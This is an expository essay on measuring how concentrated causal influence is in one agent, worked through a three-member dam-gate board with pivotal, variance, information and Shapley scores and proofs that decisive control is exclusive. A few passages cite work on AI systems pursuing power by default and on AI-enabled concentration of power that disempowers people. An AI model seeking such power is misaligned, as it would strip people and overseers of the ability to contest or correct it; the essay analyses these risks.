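# Concentration of causal influence in one agent, and whether accountability makes it safer

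## What it means for one agent to have most of the influence

Causal influence is concentrated in one agent when that agent's choices make most of the difference to an outcome and everyone else's make little or none. The agent may be a person, a company, a state or an AI system. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to define this kind of influence. Philosophers and computer scientists later developed mathematical theories of causation that make the definitions more precise. Writers on AI safety have taken up the subject because they fear that advanced AI could leave very few agents making very large decisions.

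Suppose three people, A, B and C, sit on a board that decides each evening whether a dam gate opens. The board could use any of four rules: A alone decides, the majority decides, the gate opens only if all three agree, or there is no vote and each member has a switch that reverses the gate's position. Under the first rule, A has all the influence. Under the other three, the members have as much influence as one another, but what each can do to the gate differs a good deal from rule to rule.

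### Agents, outcomes and interventions

The outcome here is the gate's position, a variable whose value is either open or closed. An agent is anything that chooses among options in pursuit of goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed distinguishing agents from other things by whether they would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If an engineer crossed the wires so that a vote to open closed the gate, and told A, A would start voting the other way. A log jammed in the gate may affect the water level just as much, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay where it is however the gate was wired.

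An AI system that has finished its training by reinforcement learning will not, in general, adapt to such a change, so under this test Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not the finished policy. The looser definition is enough for questions about influence, because a frozen policy can still open gates. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues add that agency is relative to the variables in the model. For example, a man whose sprinkler has broken is not an agent in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still act in other ways.

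A structural causal model gives an exact meaning to "would have made a difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the biologist Sewall Wright. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) defines such a model as having four parts: the variables it explains, background variables it does not explain, a function for each explained variable that fixes its value from the others, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the gate model, the explained variables are the members' actions (1 for a vote to open or a thrown switch, 0 otherwise) and the gate's position G (1 for open, 0 for closed). The background variables are whatever leads the members to act as they do, such as the river gauge or a weather forecast. Each of the four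 rules is a different function for G.

An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. For example, do(A = 1) fixes A's action at 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. Mossé and colleagues say that one variable influences another if two interventions that differ only in the value they set for the first can produce different values of the second. Under majority rule, B's vote influences the gate, because when A votes to open it and C votes against, B's vote decides whether it opens. If A alone decides, B's vote has no influence, however the others vote.

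An agent is pivotal when changing its action would change the outcome, with the others' actions held fixed. It has decisive control when it can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do.

| Rule | Function for the gate (closed at the start) | When A is pivotal | What A can guarantee alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone decides | G = A | Always | Either position |
| Majority | G = 1 if A + B + C is at least 2 | When B and C disagree | Nothing |
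| All must agree to open | G = A × B × C | When B and C both vote to open | Closed only |
| Switches | G = 1 if A + B + C is odd | Always | Nothing |

With the switches, A is always pivotal, just as when A alone decides, but A cannot guarantee any outcome because B can undo whatever A does. Unanimity gives each member a veto, which is half of decisive control, since any member can keep the gate shut but none can open it alone. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can guarantee from the exact set of outcomes that its action leaves open to the others. Under unanimity, a vote against opening leaves only the shut position possible, while a vote to open leaves both positions possible. In the paper's example, two robots send simultaneous inputs to the controller of a warehouse gate. The example shows that arrangements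 can match in every guarantee and still differ in the outcomes that actions leave open.

An agent's causal influence is how much the outcome would differ if the agent's action changed and other things responded as they would. Unlike being pivotal, it is a matter of degree, and numerical measures disagree about how to count it. Suppose A, B and C decide by majority vote whether to open a gate, B votes after A and always copies A, and all three vote to open it. If A's vote changed while B's stayed fixed, the gate would still open on two votes, so A was not pivotal. But if B responded to the change, B would switch too, C would be outvoted, and the gate would stay shut. A therefore had influence that a count of pivotal votes would miss.

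How others respond depends on what they know. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents choose their policies, which the agents can take into account, from interventions made afterwards, which they cannot. If A adopts a standing policy of opening the gate and the others hear of it, a member who fears floods may change her own policy. Any claim about A's influence over a whole season of openings has to account for such responses, which can't occur in a single secret ballot.

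### Correlation, resources, control and responsibility

Influence is easy to confuse with correlation. In his 1957 political science paper *The Concept of Power*, Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he has power over the traffic, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who turns the same drivers off their usual road has power over them because he changes where they go.

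A subtler case arose when Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions tracked their votes. A senator who guessed the majority and voted with it, whom Dahl called a chameleon, would come top of such a ranking while influencing nobody. On the dam board, B would be a chameleon if A alone decided and B had learned A's habits well enough to vote the same way. The minutes would show B's vote and the gate in perfect agreement, but changing B's vote would not move the gate.

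Dahl attributed the problem to missing records of what senators did before the roll call. Better records would help, but a senator who campaigned only for bills that were going to pass anyway could still look influential. Mossé and colleagues note that inferring the effect of an intervention from observational data requires some assumption about the causal structure.

Holding resources is also different from having influence. Dahl called resources the base of power and described the base as inert until someone exploits it. He gave the example of a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely to read it, the chance doesn't change. If Dahl threatens to fail him, it rises to 99 in 100. Dahl had the right to fail Jones in both cases but used it only when he made the threat. Holsti, in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International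 Relations*, similarly criticized writers who call a country's military forces its power, because those forces are a capability, which is distinct from influence.

In the dam board example, suppose A alone decides what happens to the gate, while C owns the land on both banks. Owning the land does not by itself let C affect the gate. C might affect it by offering A the land in exchange for a vote, in which case the model should include that offer as one of C's possible actions. A model that leaves out such options will understate the influence of rich agents.

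Decisive control requires more than influence, and an agent without it can still help cause the outcome. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) describes three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk. All three push, though any two could do it and none could do it alone. No single push is necessary or sufficient, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the assassins killed the man, and Abizadeh treats each as a partial cause. The dam board has the same structure when all three members vote to open under majority rule.

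Abizadeh also describes a case that is harder for any definition based on actions. A mafia godfather's henchmen anticipate his wishes and kill a police officer without a word from him. Nothing he did that week caused the killing, but the henchmen would have acted differently if he had wanted something else. A causal model can capture his influence if the modeller intervenes on his wishes as well as his actions.

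Moral responsibility differs from influence because it depends partly on what the agent knew. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, first defines a purely causal quantity, the degree of responsibility, as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's action critical to the result. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is critical and scores 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote scores 1/6. The paper then defines blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given its beliefs.

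*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) uses a firing squad to illustrate how blame can be spread evenly across a group when only one member has causal influence. One of ten marksmen has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame of 1/10.

Even an agent's degree of causal responsibility does not measure its control over the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter casts a block of eight votes and another casts a block of three, all for the same candidate. The larger block settles the election by itself, but the smaller voter has responsibility 1/2, because those three votes would have decided the election if the larger voter had split the eight evenly.

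### Three claims about one agent at a time

The idea that influence sits with one agent at a time contains three separate claims.

- Possibility claim: influence over an outcome can lie wholly with one agent.
- Exclusivity claim: at most one agent at a time can control a given outcome.
- Tendency claim: influence tends to gather in one agent unless something prevents it.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A board on which A alone decides makes the possibility claim true, but it gives no reason to think that other boards are moving toward control by one member. It also doesn't establish exclusivity. If three members each have a switch that can reverse the gate at will, and that counts as control, then all three have control. If only unanimous boards were allowed, nobody could have decisive control of a gate, so exclusivity would be trivially true and the possibility claim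 would be false. If influence gathered in one agent year after year but never became total, the tendency claim would be true and the possibility claim false.

The claims also need different evidence. One example proves the possibility claim, and one counterexample refutes the exclusivity claim once "control" has a fixed meaning. The tendency claim needs many cases followed over time. Its last clause can make it untestable, because a defender can always blame some unnamed obstacle when influence stays spread out, so anyone who asserts the claim should list the obstacles beforehand.

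*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes part of how one agent could come to have most of the influence. On its simplest definition, an agent gains power when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose actions that enlarge this set. The result covers only what one agent will choose, not whether it will succeed when others also seek power. Three board members who all try to gain more power may block one another.

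A claim that one agent has most of the influence must specify an outcome, a set of agents and a time before it can be true or false. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) considered three people with equal chances to influence a decision and no chance to influence each other. A definition based on influence over the decision gives each of them a third of the power, while definitions based on influence over other people give each of them none. Riker also noted that shares of the first kind always sum to one, so power can change hands but never disappear. Under such a definition, A can gain power only if someone else loses it, regardless of how the agents actually affect the outcome.

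An agent's influence also needs to be assessed separately for each outcome. Dahl criticised a study of a Southern city whose author asked leaders which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on a community project, and concluded from their answers that a small group was at the top. The author had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, where the rankings might have differed. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) gives an example in which three agents pick objects in turn. The first alone determines which object she gets and can affect what the second gets, while the third takes what remains and has no influence, even over her own object.

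Concentration is a comparison between agents, so it depends on which agents are included. If we count the whole board as one agent, it has decisive control of the gate under all four rules. If we add a technician who can cut the power to the motor, A loses decisive control even when only A's vote counts.

Influence can shift over time as others commit themselves. Under unanimity the three members begin as equals, but once B and C have irrevocably voted to open, A alone decides. If the members throw their switches in turn, once each and in sight of the gate, whoever goes last has decisive control, which nobody had when all three acted at once. Starting the analysis too late can mislead by leaving out earlier influence. In another of Dahl's examples, a company president announces new policies and his officials comply immediately, but the head of sales had already proposed every one of them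 to him.

### Why concentrated influence counts as a catastrophic risk

If nobody can overrule an agent, a single error or bad motive can cause harm as large as the outcome the agent controls. *Who shapes global risk* observes that ordinary people have no influence on whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, and that the power to affect such events usually lies with very few groups. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. People can then no longer expect a bad controller to lose its place eventually. The usual proposal is accountability, a relation in which an agent must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences,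 because it promises to change how the controlling agent behaves without taking away its ability to act. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* similarly argues that allocating accountability for harms from AI agents should create incentives to make those harms less likely and less severe. However, accountability requires somebody to hold to account, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single human or automated agency is the cause.

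## Measuring an agent's influence and how concentrated it is

To hold the most influential agent to account, people first have to identify it and know how much more influence it has than the others. Four kinds of score can help: the probability that an agent is pivotal, the share of the outcome's variance attributed to it, the information that passes from its action to the outcome, and the average of what it adds to groups of other agents. All four apply before a decision, whereas degrees of responsibility apply after it.

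All these scores depend on how likely the agents are to take each action. Suppose for now that A, B and C each vote independently to open the dam gate with probability 1/2, and that under the switch rule each throws her switch with probability 1/2. If A alone decides, A gets 1 on every score and the others get 0. Under the other three rules, the scores differ from one another.

### Pivotal votes

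Political scientists call the probability of being pivotal the Banzhaf index, after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. Computer scientists call it influence, and Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, credit their definition to Ben-Or and Linial. If f is the rule and x is a random list of votes, then

influence of i = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with i's vote reversed)].

On the majority board, the other two members disagree half the time, so each member scores 1/2. Under unanimity, each member scores 1/4, the chance that both others vote to open. A switch holder scores 1.

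A can score 1 and still be unable to steer the gate. If she wants it open and cannot see the other switches, the gate has an even chance of ending up open whether or not she throws hers. The average causal effect, Pr(G = 1 | do(A = 1)) − Pr(G = 1 | do(A = 0)), measures this kind of steering. It is 1/2 under majority, 1/4 under unanimity and 0 with the switches. An exercise in O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021) shows that the size of this effect equals the pivotal probability only when the agent's vote always pushes the outcome the same way. This condition holds under majority, where a vote to open never shuts the gate, but fails with the switches, because throwing one can open or shut the gate depending on the others.

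### Shares of the variance

Statisticians face a similar problem when they want to know which of a computer model's many uncertain inputs matter. They often use a pair of Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Both are based on the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a gate that opens with probability p.

- First-order index of A: Var(E[G | A]) / Var(G). This is the share of the variance that disappears, on average, when somebody learns A's vote and nothing else.
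- Total index of A: E[Var(G | B, C)] / Var(G). This is the share that remains when somebody knows every vote except A's.

Under majority rule the gate opens half the time, so the variance of the outcome is 1/4. If A votes to open, the chance of opening rises to 3/4, and if A votes against, it falls to 1/4. Those two chances have a variance of 1/16, which is 1/4 of the outcome's variance, so A's first-order index is 1/4. The total index uses the variance that remains once B's and C's votes are known. Half the time B and C agree, and no variance remains. The other half, A decides, and the full 1/4 remains. The average remaining variance is 1/8, which is half of the outcome's variance, so A's total index is 1/2.

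The unanimous gate opens with probability 1/8, so its outcome has a variance of 7/64. A's vote can change the chance of opening from 0 to 1/4, which contributes 1/64 to the variance and gives her a first-order index of 1/7. Once B's and C's votes are known, the remaining variance averages 1/16, so A's total index is 4/7. With the switches, the chance of opening is 1/2 whatever A does, so her first-order index is 0. Her total index is 1, because the chance is also still 1/2 when only the other two switches are known.

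The two indices differ because of joint effects, where one vote's effect depends on the others. Under majority rule, the three first-order indices sum to 3/4, and the remaining quarter of the variance comes from the interaction of all three votes. The total indices count that quarter once for each member and sum to 3/2, so neither set splits the variance into shares that sum to 1.

Dividing by the variance can also mislead. For a yes/no outcome with fair votes, the total index equals the pivotal probability divided by four times the variance. A member of the unanimous board therefore has a higher total index than a member of the majority board (4/7 against 1/2), although she is pivotal half as often. This happens because the unanimous board rarely approves anything, so its outcome has a smaller variance to divide by.

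O'Donnell also describes a family of scores that, for a rule that opens the gate half the time, runs from the first-order index to the total index. These scores multiply each joint effect by a factor ρ, between 0 and 1, for every other voter involved in it. A majority member then scores 1/4 + ρ²/4, and each of the three switch holders scores ρ². The discount matters most in large groups. With 50 switches and ρ = 0.9, each holder scores less than 0.006, though her undiscounted total index is still 1. More generally, at ρ = 0.9 no more than 100 voters can score 0.1 or above, however many take part. A small discount on joint effects therefore limits how many agents can have noticeable influence, but the limit is well above one.

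### Information and cut wires

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat the arrows of a causal model as wires. Imagine that a saboteur cuts the wire from A's button to the gate's controller and feeds the loose end random votes. These have the same frequency of yes and no as A's own, but no connection to what A pressed. If P is the original probability distribution over votes and gate positions, and P_S is the distribution after the cut, the strength of A's arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

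D(P‖P_S) = Σ P log₂(P / P_S).

The strength is measured in bits and is zero if the cut changes nothing. When the agents act independently, the formula reduces to the conditional mutual information between A's vote and the gate, which is how much A's vote reduces uncertainty about the gate for someone who already knows how B and C voted. A's fair vote removes one bit of uncertainty when she is pivotal and none otherwise, so the strengths are 1/2 bit under majority, 1/4 under unanimity and 1 with the switches, matching the pivotal scores.

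When votes depend on each other, the measure can detect influence that conditional mutual information misses. Suppose B always copies A on the majority board. B's vote then reveals A's, so the conditional mutual information between A and the gate is zero. But cutting A's wire still affects the gate. When C disagrees with A and B, the random vote that replaces A's breaks the tie between B and C, and half the time it breaks it the wrong way. The strength of A's arrow is 1/2 bit, and C's is zero.

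B's arrow also has a strength of 1/2 bit, although B only copies A. The formula measures only the direct connection from each member to the gate, so it leaves out A's influence through B's vote. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that the total influence of one set of variables on another is difficult to quantify.

Adding up the strengths doesn't give shares either. In one of the paper's examples, an encoder sends the same bit down 2k + 1 wires and a decoder takes the majority. Cutting any k of the wires changes nothing, so each wire has a strength of zero, yet all of them together have a strength of one bit. Similarly, if five board members all took orders from the same telephone caller, each would score zero even though the caller controlled the gate. The separate strengths can also add up to more than the joint strength. When two identical inputs feed a gate that works like the switches,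 each has a strength of one bit, and so do both together.

Researchers have also used the idea in robotics, where influence varies with the situation. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a robot arm can move an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it. They computed the mutual information between the arm's action and the object's next position separately for each situation. In a simulated pick-and-place task, their estimate distinguished situations with influence from those without it at 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A baseline based on physical contact reached 0.79. Averaging over a board's decisions can similarly hide the influence of a member who decides everything on flood nights and nothing on other nights.

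### Shapley division

The Shapley value, from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, produces shares that add up. It takes a number v(S) for what each group S achieves and gives every agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the full group of n could assemble:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave out i. One natural choice for v(S) is the share of the gate's variance that S's votes explain. If somebody learns the majority board's votes one after another, they explain 1/4, another 1/4 and then 1/2. Each member is equally likely to come first, second or last, so each gets the average, 1/3. With the switches the last one learned explains everything and the earlier ones nothing, and the average is again 1/3.

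Influence shares that always sum to one don't measure the absolute level of influence. Any rule that treats three members alike gives each of them 1/3, whether they are pivotal every night or once a year.

| Rule | Pivotal probability | First-order index | Total index | Causal strength (bits) | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone decides | A 1, others 0 | A 1, others 0 | A 1, others 0 | A 1, others 0 | A 1, others 0 |
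| Majority | 1/2 each | 1/4 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| All must agree to open | 1/4 each | 1/7 each | 4/7 each | 1/4 each | 1/3 each |
| Switches | 1 each | 0 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1/3 each |

### A concentration index

Economists measure market concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. The same index can measure the concentration of influence, with each agent's share being its influence score divided by the sum of all agents' scores. The index is 1 when one agent has all the influence and 1/n when n agents have equal influence.

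Rule by A has a concentration index of 1. Majority, unanimity and the switches all score 1/3 on the pivotal measure, although their members are pivotal half the time, a quarter of the time and always, respectively, so the index should be reported with the raw scores. With first-order indices, concentration is undefined for the switches because the calculation divides zero by zero. Different distributions can also have the same index. For example, an index of 1/2 could come from two equal agents, or from one agent with two thirds of the influence and two with a sixth each.

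The index also depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose A now has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and the gate needs 51 to open. C's single vote has as much influence as B's 49, because the gate opens exactly when A and at least one of the other two vote to open it. A is pivotal whenever B or C votes to open, which has probability 3/4. B is pivotal only when A votes to open and C does not, which has probability 1/4, and the probability is the same for C.

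| What the shares measure | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes held | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Pivotal probability (Banzhaf) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.44 |
| First-order index | 9/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.69 |
| Shapley share of variance | 31/45 | 7/45 | 7/45 | 0.52 |

By all the influence measures, B has much less influence than A, and C has some influence, though their vote counts suggest otherwise. The measures give different results on whether influence is more or less concentrated than votes, so a report that influence has become "more concentrated" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure.

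### Whether influence is scarce

If the total amount of influence were fixed, one agent could gain influence only if others lost it. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a forum post by midco, proves a theorem of this kind, called IMPACT-scarcity, though midco describes the results as "essentially my own unreviewed work". The post grew out of research on POWER, which measures an agent's expected ability to achieve varied goals.

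The IMPACT of a variable v on an outcome O is the change in the expected outcome when somebody who already knows v's direct causes learns v itself:

I(v) = E[O | v and its direct causes] − E[O | its direct causes].

The theorem is that the variances of these changes, summed over all the variables, cannot exceed the variance of O. To prove this, we reveal the variables one at a time, causes before effects, and update the expected outcome at each step. The updates are uncorrelated and add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the average one, so their variances sum to exactly Var(O). A variable's IMPACT is its update averaged over the earlier variables that are not its direct causes, and averaging cannot increase variance.

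When agents act independently, their actions have no causes in the model, and the variance of an action's IMPACT is the numerator of its first-order Sobol index. The theorem then reduces to the standard fact that first-order indices sum to at most 1, so it doesn't depend on the unreviewed proof. The post adds a version for agents who respond to each other. In one of its examples, a referee tosses a coin, every player shouts the result, and they all win if it is heads. The coin has all the IMPACT and the players have none, even though each shout predicts the outcome perfectly.

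In another of midco's examples, which is equivalent to the switch rule, everyone flips a coin and the group wins if the number of heads is odd. Every player's IMPACT is zero, so the bound holds with a gap equal to the whole variance. With three players, Shapley division gives each a third of the variance, so IMPACT and the Shapley value differ on this game, although midco suggests in a comment that they are analogous.

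Influence is therefore scarce when an agent exerts it regardless of what the others do. If A's first-order index is 0.9, the other agents' first-order indices add up to at most 0.1, and no two agents can both have one above 1/2. Total indices have no such limit, and in the switches example all three members have the maximum at once.

Pivotal probabilities aren't scarce either, and dictatorship has the lowest sum of them of any balanced rule, meaning a rule that opens the gate half the time. Garban and Steif (2011) hint at a short proof in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*. If two independent elections use the same balanced rule, their results differ with probability 1/2. Suppose the first list of votes is turned into the second, one voter at a time. Each voter's vote changes half the time, so the result flips at her step with probability equal to half her pivotal probability.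 If the two results differ, the result must have flipped at some step, so half the sum of the pivotal probabilities is at least 1/2, and the sum is at least 1.

A dictator, who is always pivotal while nobody else ever is, reaches exactly 1. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, gives a formula that explains why other rules exceed it: the sum counts each joint effect once for every voter involved, while the variance counts it once. To have a sum of 1, a balanced rule must have no joint effects, and a yes/no rule without joint effects can depend on only one voter. (The gate might do the opposite of what she votes for, which leaves her influence unchanged.)

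If the dam board switches from majority rule to letting A decide alone, B and C each lose 1/2 and A gains only 1/2, so the members' total influence falls from 3/2 to 1. The drop is larger in bigger groups, because the total under majority rule is about 0.8 times the square root of the number of voters, while the total with a single decider is always 1. According to Bun, the majority-rule total is roughly the largest possible under any rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts a proposal's chances.

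A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 depends on the same property of dictatorship. Suppose the gate can be shut, half open or fully open, and the members rank the three positions and settle each pair by a vote. Majority voting can go in a circle, with each position losing to another. Arrow proved that if a unanimous preference must always win, dictatorship is the only rule that never produces a circle. O'Donnell adds that a rule which almost never produces circles must be close to a dictatorship. Majority voting is not close to one, yet it avoids circles about 91 percent of the time in a large electorate with random rankings. To be completely consistent, a group would have to accept concentrated influence, but it can avoid that concentration if it tolerates an occasional deadlock.

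### The most influential voter in a large group

If the pivotal probabilities of n voters sum to at least 1, some voter is pivotal with probability at least 1/n. Kahn and colleagues proved a stronger bound for balanced rules with independent, fair votes. Under any such rule, some voter is pivotal with probability at least c × log(n)/n, where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule. When n is large, no balanced rule can therefore keep every voter's pivotal probability close to 1/n.

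Ben-Or and Linial had already found a rule that comes as close as the bound allows. It divides the voters into small blocks, which computer scientists call tribes, and opens the gate if any block votes unanimously in favour. With 65,536 voters, the blocks have 12 members and each voter is pivotal about once in 7,800 elections, compared with about once in 320 under majority rule.

The theorem does not support the idea that influence gathers in one place. It guarantees a minimum for the most influential voter's influence but does not bound her share of the total, and that minimum falls toward zero as the group grows. All the voters in the tribes have the same influence, so the concentration index is about 1/n, the lowest it can be.

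It is more useful for coalitions. By applying the bound repeatedly, Kahn and colleagues showed that every balanced rule has a small set of voters, a vanishing fraction of the whole, who can almost always decide the result once everyone else has voted. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) restates this in terms of bribery, where buying on the order of n/log n of the n voters is always enough. Corrupting majority rule takes far fewer bribes. In an electorate of a million fair and independent voters, the margin has a standard deviation of about 1,000 votes, so a bloc of 2,000 gets its way about 98 percent of the time. No member of the bloc is important individually, so an index that scored them one by one would show almost no concentration.

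Mathematicians have since relaxed some of the assumptions. Garban and Steif present a version for voters who lean toward yes or no. *The influence of variables in product spaces* covers voters with more than two options, and *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (Young and Pfister, 2024) allows outcomes that are numbers instead of yes or no. All three still assume that voters act independently, but members of a real board don't, because they talk to each other.

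### The assumed distribution of actions

Assuming that each member votes to open half the time is a simplification, and changing it can reverse a comparison. If each member instead votes to open nine nights in ten, the other two rarely disagree, so a majority member's pivotal probability falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Under unanimity, the other two usually both vote to open, so the pivotal probability rises from 0.25 to 0.81. Members of the unanimous board go from having half as much influence as members of the majority board to having more than four times as much. The first-order index of a switch holder, which was 0 because the votes were fair, rises to about 0.20.

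When A alone decides and sometimes votes each way, all four measures support the possibility claim. A gets the maximum score, and B and C get zero whatever the probabilities, because their votes never move the gate. Inferring the rule from the scores is more problematic.

If B and C on the unanimous board always vote to open while A tosses a coin, the gate follows A's vote. A then has all the variance and one bit of causal strength, and B and C have none, as if A alone decided. But B could still keep the gate shut by voting against opening it. The pivotal measure reflects this by giving B 1/2, because her vote would change the result whenever A votes to open, which is half the time.

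A measure can also understate an agent's influence. If A alone decides and always opens the gate, the gate's state has no variance, so both Sobol indices are undefined (zero divided by zero), and the causal strength of A's vote is zero bits. Only the pivotal probability still shows that A is in charge. Midco's post describes a more general case, a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Every action that a player is willing to take there gives the same expected reward, so each player's IMPACT on her own reward is zero, however much she could damage it by playing badly.

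Seitzer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that the agent picks its actions uniformly at random. They prove that if the agent's choice of action makes no difference in a given situation under a policy that gives every action some chance, it makes no difference there under any other policy. Random actions are therefore enough to show whether the agent has influence in that situation, though the amount still depends on the probabilities. Another option is to take the agent's maximum influence over all the ways it might act, which reinforcement learning researchers call empowerment. By that measure, when A decides alone, she has one bit of influence even if she never votes to shut the gate.

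Janzing and colleagues considered the maximum but preferred to weight actions by how often they occur, partly because data on rare actions are too sparse to estimate their effects. Weighting by frequency is reasonable for describing how a system usually behaves, but it is less suitable for judging the risk of a catastrophe, which may come from an action the agent has never taken.

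## Whether two agents can control the same outcome at once

Two agents can control the same outcome at once if control means being pivotal, as the switches example shows. The exclusivity claim does hold for decisive control, since a short proof shows that at most one agent can have it at a time.

### Why decisive control is exclusive

Game theorists use effectivity functions to record what each group of agents can guarantee. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg used them in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a voting committee. For each coalition C, the function E lists the sets of outcomes into which C can force the result. *Beyond Ability* (2026) restates the standard definition:

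X ∈ E(C) if and only if C has a joint action that puts the outcome in X, whatever everyone else does.

Under unanimity, A can force {closed} but not {open}. Under majority rule, A alone can force only {open, closed}, which is trivial because the gate is always in one of those positions. A and B together can force either position.

Suppose that A can force the outcome into a set X and B can force it into a set Y. Each can do so whatever the other agents do, so if both act at the same time, the outcome lies in both X and Y. The two sets must therefore overlap. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, calls the general property superadditivity, which means that two coalitions with no members in common can together force the outcome into the overlap of the sets each could force separately.

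An agent with decisive control can force every possible value of the outcome. If A and B both had decisive control of the gate, A could force it open while B forced it closed, but the gate can't be both. Two agents therefore cannot both have decisive control of an outcome that has more than one possible value. If the gate had rusted shut, every member could guarantee that it stays closed, and Pauly notes that a game can have several dictators only when there is a single possible outcome like this.

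By the same argument, B and C cannot rule out either position, even if they act together. Any set that they can force must overlap with {open} and with {closed}, because A can force either, so it must contain both positions. In general, when one agent has decisive control, the others have no veto, even combined.

Pauly proves a related result about groups in which cooperation adds nothing. Suppose that for every outcome the whole board can force, some member can force it alone. Then one member is a dictator. The whole board can open the gate and can shut it, so some member can open it alone and some member can shut it alone. They must be the same person, because two different people could act at once, and the gate cannot be both open and shut. A group without a dictator must therefore be able to force some outcomes that no member can force alone, as the majority board can.

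The proof covers only agents that don't overlap. On the majority board, A and B together have decisive control of the gate, and so do B and C together. The two pairs can't contradict each other because B would have to vote both ways. Similarly, a company and its sole director can both have decisive control of a gate that the company owns. This reasoning doesn't extend to an adviser whom A always obeys, because A could still ignore the advice.

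### What several agents can share

Even if only one agent can fully control an outcome, several can have partial control. For example, if a gate opens only when three agents all agree, each of them can keep it shut. All three can have this power at once because they would all use it to force the gate into the same position.

Outcomes with more possible values allow more kinds of sharing. Suppose the gate can be shut, half open or fully open. A can prevent it from opening fully, and so can force the outcome into {shut, half open}. B can prevent it from shutting, and so can force the outcome into {half open, fully open}. If both use their powers, the gate ends up half open, so both affect the outcome even though neither could have chosen it alone.

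Control can be shared only up to a limit. If the gate has five positions and the members choose one by crossing off the others, a member who may cross off any four has decisive control, because she can leave whichever one she likes. If A may cross off any two, and B and C any one each, nobody has decisive control and everyone has some. The allowances cannot add up to more than four, since the members could then cross off every position. In general, an outcome with m values gives the members at most m − 1 deletions to share. A gate with two positions allows only one, so two members can't each have one. This limit applies only to deletions that a member may use on any position. Under unanimity, all three members can have a veto because each veto works only against opening.

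Agents can also bring about the same result independently. If B and C, on the unanimous board, both vote against opening the gate, each alone guarantees that it stays shut. Neither is pivotal, because the other's vote would have kept it shut. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. An investigator who assumed that exactly one agent controlled the gate that night would have no reason to choose B over C.

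Sometimes no agent can force any result, as when two members throw their switches at the same time. Pauly calls a game maximal if, whenever one side cannot force a result, the other side can prevent it. Finite games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move are always maximal, but games with simultaneous moves often aren't. The exclusivity claim therefore allows at most one agent with decisive control, and under many ordinary rules there is none.

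### What "at a time" means

With the switches, nobody has decisive control if all three members act at once, but whoever goes last has it if they act in turn and can see the gate. Suppose C goes last.

C has this control before anyone moves. She plans to throw her switch only if the gate is in the wrong position, and this works whatever A and B do. A and B can each reverse the gate on their turns, but neither can determine its final position.

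C's advantage depends on seeing the gate and on nobody acting after her. If the switches are in separate rooms with no windows, C gains nothing by going last, because her situation is the same as if everyone acted at the same time. If A can throw her switch again after C, A has decisive control instead. If everyone can keep throwing their switches until nightfall, whoever can act closest to nightfall has that control.

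Voting last gives a member less control under other rules. If the majority board votes in turn, C decides when A and B disagree, but if they agree, they settle the matter before she votes. No member then has control in any useful sense, because only one outcome is still possible. Under unanimity, A can settle the matter by casting the first vote against.

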